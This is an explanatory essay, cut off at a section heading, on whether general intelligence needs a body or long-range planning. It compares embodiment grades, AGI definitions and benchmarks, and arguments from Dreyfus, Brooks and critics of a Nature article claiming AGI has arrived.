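# Does General Intelligence Need a Body or Long-Range Planning? How to Judge the Differences Between People and AI

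## What embodiment, planning and necessity mean here

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, though definitions differ on which tasks count. Humans are the standard example. Researchers disagree about whether any AI system has it, and much of the disagreement concerns two differences between people and machines. People learn by moving through a physical world, and they can pursue a goal for years. The best-known AI systems learned mostly from recorded text and images, and only recently began to carry out long tasks on their own.

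The debate over whether intelligence needs a body predates today's AI systems. One camp treats intelligence as information processing, regardless of what does the processing. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) traces this view to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work of 1976. The other camp, which includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, holds that an intelligent system has to deal with the real world directly. This view is associated with embodied cognition, a research programme that began on the fringe of cognitive science and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, now has a substantial following.

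People often combine having a body with pursuing long-range goals when they argue about general intelligence, as in "this system cannot cook dinner in a strange kitchen, so it is not general." To cook there, a system would need hands, some knowledge of how pans and onions behave, a plan that gets the rice and the fish done together, and enough persistence to finish. We can't tell from this remark which of these the system lacks, or why failing to cook dinner would mean it lacks general intelligence.

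### What the systems take in and put out

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It takes in text, and today usually images as well, and produces text one small piece at a time. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes such models as trained to predict what comes next. Current models still generate text this way, but they usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. They therefore no longer learn only from recorded data.

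An agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and so on until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), a robot must understand the instruction, split it into subtasks and find the objects before it moves. The paper divides AI into embodied systems and disembodied ones that work from static, pre-labelled data. An agent fits neither description, because it has no body but gets a new result from each action it takes.

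If someone tells all three to cook dinner, the language model can write a recipe. The agent can order the ingredients and send instructions to whoever is at home, but only the robot can pick up a knife. So "AI lacks a body" is true of the language model and the agent but false of the robot.

### What counts as a body

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, with its actions changing what it senses next. This feedback is the most important part of the definition. A cook who tilts a pan sees the oil run and tilts it back, while a language model that receives a photograph of the pan gets one view and cannot change it. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that images widen ChatGPT's input but do not give it a body with which to explore.

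Some writers define embodiment much more broadly. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, collected six notions of embodiment from the literature. The broadest counts a system as embodied if the system and its environment can each disturb the other's state. Software can meet this definition. So can a granite outcrop in Antarctica, an example from the people who proposed the definition, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the air. *Glamour muscles* (2023) holds that language models could achieve a linguistic counterpart of physical embodiment if they took a direct part in settling how people use words. Under definitions this broad, the requirement that general intelligence be embodied is very easy to meet and does not distinguish people from machines.

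It is more useful to separate embodiment into four grades. The weakest is tool use in a digital environment, where a system acts and senses the results but has no body. Ma and Narayanan describe such an agent, which roams the internet, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. They call it non-embodied because they reserve "embodiment" for presence in the physical world.

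A system with a simulated body has a position, a field of view and perhaps limbs inside a program that computes what happens when it moves. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) added such virtual bodies to Ziemke's list. A simulated cook may have to turn round to see the stove, and what it can learn about sauce depends on how the programmers modelled sauce.

A physical body interacts with the real world directly, and its shape can reduce the amount of thinking an agent has to do. Ziemke gives the example of a small wheeled robot designed to find its way by sound, as a cricket does. Its builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing the robot needed to pick out the right sounds.

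Finally, a living body has to keep itself going. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, treat embodiment as a matter of degree, and measure it by how far the state of the world can alter a system's own sensors, actuators and way of choosing actions. An ordinary simulated learner scores low, because the simulated world can't alter most of its workings and the program resets it after each failure. It would score higher if it had to find some resource to keep its eyesight. Organisms score highest, because the world can alter them drastically and nobody resets them. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* allows this grade of embodiment only to physical systems, arguing that only physical forces pose a real threat to a system's organisation.

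How hard it is for AI to meet an embodiment requirement depends on the grade of embodiment required. AI agents would already meet a requirement for digital tool use, but even a robot that cooked every dinner perfectly would not meet a requirement for a living body.

### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing actions by working out what later states they would lead to. Researchers on animal behaviour define it by contrast with habit. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* describes a habit as a stored value, which leads an animal to repeat an action that has gone well in the same situation before. Habits take little computation but are inflexible. Planning takes more, because the animal has to imagine future states, but it can handle circumstances the animal has never met. *A generative spiking neural-network model of goal-directed behaviour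 and one-step planning* adds that a world model makes this imagining possible. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions.

A cook who always starts the rice first may be acting out of habit, and nobody watching her at home could tell whether she was planning. In a kitchen with one working burner, she has to picture what happens to the fish if the rice is on the burner for twenty minutes. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* treats this ability to adapt as a hallmark of planning, which is a good reason to include the word "strange" in the kitchen remark.

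Planning depth is how many steps ahead a planner looks before it acts. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with depth. With five possible actions at every step, there are 125 sequences to compare when looking three steps ahead and 15,625 when looking six steps ahead. Searching through sequences is only one way to plan. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that a brain network can settle on a whole series of actions at once from a goal and its constraints, at least in familiar surroundings. A system that shows no sign of step-by-step search may therefore still be planning.

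Cooking also draws on abilities that are easy to confuse with planning. Reasoning is drawing conclusions, whether or not any action depends on them. Execution is carrying out the steps, and persistence is keeping a goal over time. A computer task by Craik and Bialystok, which *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* used with patients, helps to distinguish these abilities. Participants cook five foods on a touch screen and try to have them all ready at the same time. Eggs take 330 seconds, coffee 240, sausages 210, pancakes 180 and toast 120. Working out that coffee takes 90 seconds less than eggs is reasoning. Planning is using such facts to make a schedule: eggs at once, coffee after 90 seconds, sausages after 120, pancakes after 150 and toast after 210. Pressing "Start" and "Stop" is execution. Participants show persistence if they keep going back to check the food while they lay a virtual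 table, because the only sign that a food is done is a bar that has reached zero.

The touch screen removes nearly all of the physical side of cooking but keeps the timing, and the score still reflects both planning and monitoring. *Cognitive and neural plasticity in older adults’ prospective memory* describes a harder version that spreads the foods and the table over six screens, which makes both more demanding. *The cooking task* reports that some patients with frontal lobe damage score normally on standard tests of planning and related abilities but still struggle with everyday tasks. Someone who does well on a planning test may therefore still ruin a dinner, and the ruined dinner would not establish that the plan was bad.

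The claim that "AI cannot plan" needs the same care. An AI might make a poor schedule, or it might fail to follow the schedule it made. A language model that loses track of a long task when it works alone may manage the task as an agent, if its harness keeps a list of what remains to do.

### Three senses of "necessary"

Something can be necessary for human intelligence without being necessary for intelligence in general. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never come to think, given present biology and medicine. But he holds that this leaves the question wide open for other possible thinkers, including machines. Pothos and Widdows (2025) take a similar view in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They hold that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but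 that the general notion of intelligence should not depend on one particular kind of body.

The two claims are easy to confuse because there are so few agreed examples of intelligent beings. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example has a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that this does not follow, and they are right about the logic. Every agreed example also eats, but that does not show that intelligence requires eating. The examples can suggest what to investigate, but they cannot show which of their shared traits intelligence requires.

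Even when the claim is about any system, "necessary" has three senses. A feature is **necessary by definition** if it is part of what general intelligence means. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, compare this to cars: a motor is part of what it is to be a car, but fuel is not, since a car with an empty tank is still a car. No experiment on a machine can refute a claim that a feature is necessary by definition. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. Anyone who uses embodiment to separate the two can accept every test result from a system without a body and still classify its intelligence as simulated.

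Only an argument about the concept can settle the matter, and the usual argument is a hypothetical case. Chalmers imagines a system with no senses that judges one plus one to be two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If that is a coherent description of thinking, then sensing is not part of what thinking means. A defender can reply that thinking has a hidden essence, some underlying state that does require senses, and that the imagined system only does something similar. Chalmers sees no convincing candidate for this essence, and adds that a machine with only the similar state would still be on a par with a human thinker. The same form of argument can be applied to general intelligence, but his conclusion does not carry over directly, since proving theorems is far from handling a wide range of tasks. Planning is more plausibly part of the meaning of general intelligence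 than having a body is, because handling a new task often consists in working out what to do. However, the concept alone does not specify how many steps ahead a system must plan.

A feature is **necessary for learning** if no system can acquire general intelligence without it. A car needs a workshop in this sense, because it can't be built without one even though the workshop is not part of the finished car. One general system that never had the feature would refute the claim that it is necessary, but no number of failures by systems without it would prove the claim, because the next system might succeed. A person who loses the use of her limbs at forty is not a counterexample, because she learned with them. Chalmers allows for the same point about the senses. The thesis he argues against holds that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, so someone who lost her senses late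 in life would not refute it. Language models are harder to judge because people with bodies wrote the text they learn from. A general language model would refute the claim that the learner itself needs a body, but not the weaker claim that somebody's bodily experience has to enter the training data. A feature can also help learning without being necessary for it. Ma and Narayanan, for example, expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied form but deny that it has to.

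A feature is **necessary for certain tasks** if some of the tasks that general intelligence covers cannot be done without it, as a car needs a tow bar to pull a caravan. A system that lacks the feature but still does the task, perhaps in another way, is evidence against such a claim. Ma and Narayanan's agent can ask a cooperative human to act on its behalf, which gets the task done but still uses someone's hands. For plainly physical work, the claim that a body is necessary is close to trivial, because something has to move the objects. The dispute is over what this implies about general intelligence. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, and counts a property as necessary if its absence would shut a system out of some non-trivial class of domains. If kitchens and building sites form such a class, then hands are necessary for general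 intelligence under Bakshi's definition, and not only for the tasks done there.

### The kitchen remark as three claims

If the remark is a claim about definition, it means that a system without physical skill is not general, whatever else it can do. Nothing that happens in the kitchen is evidence for or against this definition, but we can test it by applying the same rule to someone whose intelligence nobody doubts, such as a chef who can no longer move her arms and runs the kitchen by talking. If the rule excludes her, its defender must either accept that result or explain why her case differs from the machine's.

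As a claim about learning, it means that the system fails because it has never handled anything, and that no system can become general without doing so. To test the part about cooking without requiring hands, the system and an experienced cook could each watch through a camera and direct the same helper, who does exactly as told, in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the system does as well as the cook, then this much practical knowledge did not require handling things. If it does worse, it has a gap that more video, a simulated kitchen or real practice might close. Only a system that was general and had never had a body would disprove the larger claim about general intelligence as a whole.

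Read as a claim about tasks, the remark means that cooking requires hands and a schedule, and that this system lacks one or the other. To test this, researchers could connect the system to a robot, have it cook in several unfamiliar kitchens, and record where each dinner goes wrong. Starting the toast too early suggests a planning problem, dropping an egg suggests an execution problem, and abandoning a meal halfway suggests a lack of persistence. A person should also attempt the same dinners by remote control, using the same robot arms and cameras. If that person drops the eggs too, the problem is probably the gripper.

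## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 57 of the 100 points they require for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few months later, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes. Both teams assessed much the same generation of models. They disagree mainly about what a system has to do to count as generally intelligent. Some definitions determine in advance whether a body or long-range planning matters.

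### Achieving goals in any environment

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviews definitions by psychologists and keeps what most of them share, which is that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, including a person or a dog. It sends actions to its environment and gets back perceptions and a reward, a number indicating how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter use a reward because they can't assume that every agent understands an explanation of its goal.

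They then turn the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. The agent's score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the sum of its expected rewards over all the environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

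The formula doesn't require a body. The agent only has to exchange signals with something that responds, and digital tool use is enough for that. Physical skill counts for little because the formula gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to generate. A realistic kitchen takes a very long program, so cooking dinner there adds almost nothing to the score, while success at very simple games adds a lot. The formula doesn't mention planning either, but some environments give a reward only after a long series of correct moves, and an agent that can't look ahead will usually miss it. *Universal Intelligence* calls planning implicit in the definition and treats intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whichever ones a system has.

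This definition is attractive because it doesn't use human beings as the yardstick, but nobody can calculate the exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to justify the weights. That objection matters for embodiment because the weights make the kitchen count for so little.

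### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. Suppose two cooks make equally good paella, one after watching it made once and the other after a thousand attempts. They are equally skilled, but the first showed more intelligence because he learned more efficiently.

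This definition doesn't require a body. Years of handling pans count as experience, so a learner who has that experience gets less credit for learning to cook a new dish. Planning is also optional, and matters only when the new tasks call for it or when it speeds up learning.

Chen and colleagues don't think efficiency matters in this way. In a passage that readers discuss in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one year. This is true of chess, but one of the two might still do better at a game neither has seen, and that is the difference Chollet wants to measure.

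### Matching human abilities

Other definitions do take people as the standard. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform and how widely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes an "Emerging" system on this scale as comparable to an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one as reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. They also want the tasks to have real value to people, and they include learning new skills among a general system's abilities. Planning matters under this definition when those tasks require it.

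A scale with several levels removes the need to name a single day on which AGI arrives. Its weakness is the phrase "most tasks", because the level a system reaches depends on which tasks the examiner lists. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match to address this.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they specify which abilities that requires. They take these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The ten domains, worth ten points each, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing,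 and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 in total. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, seven points for reasoning, four for vision, and none for storing long-term memories.

Planning is one of five abilities that share the ten points for reasoning, so a system needs it for full marks but could get a respectable score without it. The list doesn't include persistence, though the memory domain tests whether a system keeps what it has learned, which it must do to pursue a goal for years.

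Motor skill and touch are missing, and the closest thing to a motor test is moving a pointer on a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues say they left out physical abilities on purpose, to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. The theory they started from doesn't make this distinction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that a standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement.

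*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but makes the opposite choice. Its generality score is half the average over the cognitive domains plus half the score for sensing and moving. A system with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensing and moving would get 0.5 out of 1, but could still get 100 out of 100 on the measure from Hendrycks and colleagues. The designers of each score chose how much weight to give the body, so neither score can be evidence of how much a body matters.

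The ten domains have a clear advantage because psychologists fixed the structure in advance, so nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing which parts a system is good at (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). The same paper also finds the definition ambiguous, because it excludes autonomous agency without stating whether performing when prompted is enough. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories still gets nine points, and he doubts that anything unable to retain new information could be generally intelligent.

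### Doing jobs and passing exams

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good track records, used a definition based on job performance. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes trial lawyers and project managers but not cooks or bricklayers. The definition therefore doesn't require a body, but it does require planning, because much of a project manager's work is deciding now what must be ready in three months.

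This definition is useful for someone who wants to know when AI could take over office work. But it is a very strict definition of general intelligence, since falling short at a single job is enough to fail it, and no human is that good at every such job.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about general AI, and each lists tests that a single system must pass. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a fairly short text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It also has to score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US university entrance exam), and learn to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. The character it steers in the game is at most a simulated body, and the game is notorious for rewarding players only after long sequences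 of correct moves.

The "first general AI system" has to build a complicated model car with robot hands, following written instructions. This requires a physical body, although the instructions supply much of the plan. The system must also pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send images and sound. Finally, it must answer exam questions across dozens of subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

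In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the weakly general system in August 2028 and the general one in October 2032. Robotics may explain only part of that four-year gap. The question about the general system also requires a harder Turing test and broader exams and adds a programming test, and forecasters may expect delays from any of these. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask the same question without the model car.

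### One agent under every definition

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a reasonable test case. The table lists each definition's requirements and the verdict on Astra when it runs as an agent.

| Definition | Body | Planning | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Intelligence* | Optional | Optional, but many environments reward it | A matter of degree, with no pass mark |
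| Chollet | Optional | Optional | A matter of degree, with no pass mark |
| *Levels of AGI* | Optional | Not named, but many tasks need it | At least Emerging; Competent not established |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Absent | Required for full marks | Undecided; depends partly on memory |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Absent | Required by many of the jobs | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general | At most a simulated one | Not named, but the video game rewards it | Not shown |
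| Metaculus, first general | Physical body required | Needed for the assembly, with instructions supplied | Not shown |

Neither of the first two definitions gives a yes-or-no answer. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, are evidence of how well it handles novelty, but they don't measure how much training it needed to achieve them, which Chollet's definition also counts.

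*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that systems of about 2024 were rated Emerging on the DeepMind scale, and there is no reason to rate Astra lower. Whether Astra is Competent depends on the list of tasks. To meet the ten-domain definition, Astra would need full marks for storing memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. If Astra's harness writes notes to a file and reads them back the next day, an examiner has to decide whether that counts as remembering. Reynolds regards such outside storage as a way to fake persistence, but someone who cares only about what the whole agent can do may well accept it.

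The Forecasting Research Institute's definition gives the firmest verdict, because a system fails it by falling short in just one occupation. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the company's automated "research intern" as doing well-defined tasks under human direction, which is well short of what the best researchers do. The Metaculus verdicts are weaker, because "not shown" means only that no system has yet passed the full list in public. The weakly general question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, a condition that has little to do with ability and is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the internet.

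### The dispute over the *Nature* article

The claim that AGI has already arrived is older than the *Nature* article. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models qualified because they could handle tasks nobody had trained them for. They also distinguished prescriptive criticism, which holds that AGI must by definition be built a certain way, from empirical criticism, which predicts that a certain way of building AI won't work. A system built that way would refute the empirical criticism by passing a good test.

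Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition: a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require both breadth, which is ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which is strong performance within those domains. Johnson, in an account published by the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues say that current models meet the first two, and that we don't require more of individual people before calling them intelligent.

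Chen and colleagues answer that the objection about bodies reflects a human-centred bias. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, was no less intelligent because he could not move. Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with their definition of general intelligence, which is based on what humans can do, because controlling one's body is arguably one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. Chen and colleagues could close this gap by stating that motor control is not a cognitive task, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do, but then the definition itself would exclude the body and the alien example would add nothing to the argument.

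Will Conner, another commenter, points out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so he is a poor analogy for a system with neither. Conner also suggests that people who ask for embodiment often care instead about whether an intelligent system receives feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it. AI agents already get feedback from their tools, so this requirement counts against them far less than requiring a body would.

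On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form goals independently and that even coding agents usually wait for a user to set the task. They reply that intelligence doesn't need autonomy, and compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers correctly whenever someone asks. Conner thinks that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. His requirement conflates choosing one's own goals with persistence, which a system also needs when someone else sets the goal. An oracle could write a perfect schedule for dinner, but it would not notice that the fish was ready early unless someone asked. The comparison therefore makes a fair case that a system can be intelligent without choosing its goals, but a much weaker one that a system without persistence can do almost everything a human can.

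In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus put more weight on this point. They write that today's models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and rely on people to set up tasks and correct the results. They argue that such systems fall short of the original standards of AGI, citing Legg and Hutter as well as Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that includes Marcus. Those two sources support only part of the complaint. In *Universal Intelligence* the agent's goal comes from outside, as a reward, and the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues don't include autonomous agency. Trouble with long tasks would lower a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but the claim that models have this trouble is an empirical one about the models of early 2026, and tests on newer models can overturn it.

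The third objection is that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A model that can predict what happens to a pot of rice if someone turns off the burner after five minutes would, to that extent, have a world model. Ali Hasan replies on Daily Nous that they ignore John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following a rule book. It is meant to show that correct answers don't prove understanding. But a planner can use correct predictions whether or not anything in the system understands them.

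Several other critics care more about how a system works than about what it does. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Tim Maudlin, on Daily Nous, gives the example of an enormous look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that we should judge behaviour together with what we know about its origin. Because engineers built language models to produce human-like text, such text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

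Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", and that it is too broad to separate real intelligence from imitation, just as "yellow metal" is too broad to separate gold from pyrite. In his view, intelligence essentially consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to the next. He thinks computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so improving them can only produce a better imitation of intelligence, just as improving a conjuring trick can't turn it into magic.

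Feser's criticism is prescriptive in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, and no test result could rebut it. It also doesn't support the view that AI lacks general intelligence because it lacks a body or a long-range plan. His account of intelligence mentions neither, and a robot that ran a restaurant for ten years would fail his standard just as a chatbot does.

Some philosophers responded favorably. Martin Peterson found the article fairly convincing, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini commented on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* that the article's conclusion had been true for more than two years. A less convinced commenter there suggested that it would be more useful to ask what embodiment does for learning.

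### Whether "general" means anything

Some critics reject the question itself. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. In a July 2026 reply to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the "G" in AGI as nonsense. LeCun has long argued that human intelligence is specialised, and seems general to us because we rarely think of the problems we can't solve.

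Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar idea in detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. If these limits don't count against human intelligence, we should be careful about counting a language model's failures in the environments we favour against its intelligence. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that any single score for it depends on arbitrary choices about which goals count and how much. The two scores based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, one with no points for movement and the other with half, illustrate this well.

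Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't fully support LeCun's conclusion. They accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, so "general" still marks a real difference, even if generality comes in degrees and along many dimensions. Their argument does imply that a single result proves little about how general a system is, whether the system ruins dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen or scores very high on an IQ test.

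A definition that scores each ability separately is best for judging whether a body or long-range planning is what AI lacks. The ten domains come closest, provided that the reader looks at the score for each domain rather than the total. Physical skill and persistence on long tasks need to be added and scored separately. Readers who think physical skill is irrelevant to intelligence can then ignore that score, and those who disagree can see how much it changes the result.

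## Weighing the arguments that intelligence needs a body

A system without a body scores lower on physical skill, and readers can decide for themselves how much that matters. But some researchers think the other abilities also depend on having a body, so a system without one could never be generally intelligent. They offer six main arguments, which don't all lead to the same conclusion. Some are about how a system learns, others are about what thinking is, and at least one is only about human intelligence.

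### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). His argument runs roughly as follows:

- A computer can only use knowledge that someone has stated as facts and rules.
- Nobody can fully state everyday skill and common sense in that form, because people acquire them by dealing with the world through their bodies.
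- So a computer cannot have everyday skill or common sense.

A cook's rule for frying onions, "Take them off when they are golden", is wrong for a white sauce and for a heavy pan that keeps cooking after the flame is out. She can add a rule for each exception, but then she needs more rules for recognising when an exception applies. Dreyfus thought that skilled people escape this regress because practice has taught them to see what a situation calls for without following any rules.

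This was a strong argument against the AI of its day, when programmers wrote the rules. It doesn't work against neural networks, which learn from examples and can use a pattern that nobody has put into words. In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus accepted that networks don't need explicit rules, but argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. This revised argument makes a body necessary for learning. It is also a prediction about how networks will behave, so tests could provide evidence against it.

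Ma and Narayanan, who hold that intelligence doesn't need a body, answer a related worry, which they trace to Dreyfus, that the physical world contains more detail than symbols can represent. They appeal to the sampling theorem, which states that a signal measured at more than twice its highest frequency can be reconstructed without loss. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so slightly more than 40,000 measurements per second are enough to capture everything they can hear. But the theorem only helps with signals that somebody recorded. A cook kneading dough relies on how it pushes back against her hands, and a cooking video doesn't record that.

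They also argue that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, and cite models that learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual data alone. They concede, however, that learning this way is extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to gain physical intuition. That concession supports the view that a body is necessary in practice for learning physical intuition, but it doesn't extend to mathematics or law.

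### Intelligence built up from perception and action

Rodney Brooks had a different objection to the same programs, which reasoned about a symbolic description of the world that researchers had given them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough has little need for a stored copy.

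Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so Allen sat in the middle of a room and hurried away when someone approached. The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. Allen seemed to pursue goals, though Brooks had built it from much simpler behaviours. He and his colleagues later fitted a three-layer program for a toy car onto a single chip with 256 logic gates.

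To get from robots to intelligence in general, Brooks turned to evolution:

- Life took about three billion years to produce the first vertebrates, while humans have existed for 2.5 million years and writing for about 5,000.
- This suggests that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do both.
- So anyone who wants to build an intelligent system has to connect its representations to the physical world through sensors and actuators.

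The conclusion is that a body is necessary for learning, if the way engineers build a system counts as part of how it learns. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of how difficult that ability is. Natural selection doesn't aim at language, which may have appeared late because earlier animals had little use for it. Brooks considers the rival view that symbols were the great breakthrough and that engineers can start from them, but he answers that mobile robots using symbols performed worse than his. That is good evidence about how to build mobile robots, but it doesn't show that a system must move around before it can reason. Language models have since acquired language and much expert knowledge without moving through physical space, although they learned both from text written by people who had done so.

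A direct reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposes studying software agents, or "softbots", in real software environments such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there are cheap, and researchers can work on problems like planning with incomplete information without first solving vision and movement. Today's AI agents are close descendants of softbots, and they often follow Brooks's advice to check the world rather than rely on a stale description of it. A coding agent can list the files in a folder instead of remembering them, and can run a program to see whether it works. Brooks was right about the value of checking, but the world an agent checks doesn't have to be physical.

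His slogan is less useful for planning. A cook can look at the rice to see whether it is done, but looking won't tell her whether it will be done before the fish. For that she needs some kind of internal model. Brooks objected mainly to traditional symbolic models, and *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later remark that critics often thought he rejected representation altogether. He has not given up the general idea, and according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he recently republished his 2011 paper *The Case for Embodied Intelligence*.

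### Symbols defined only by other symbols

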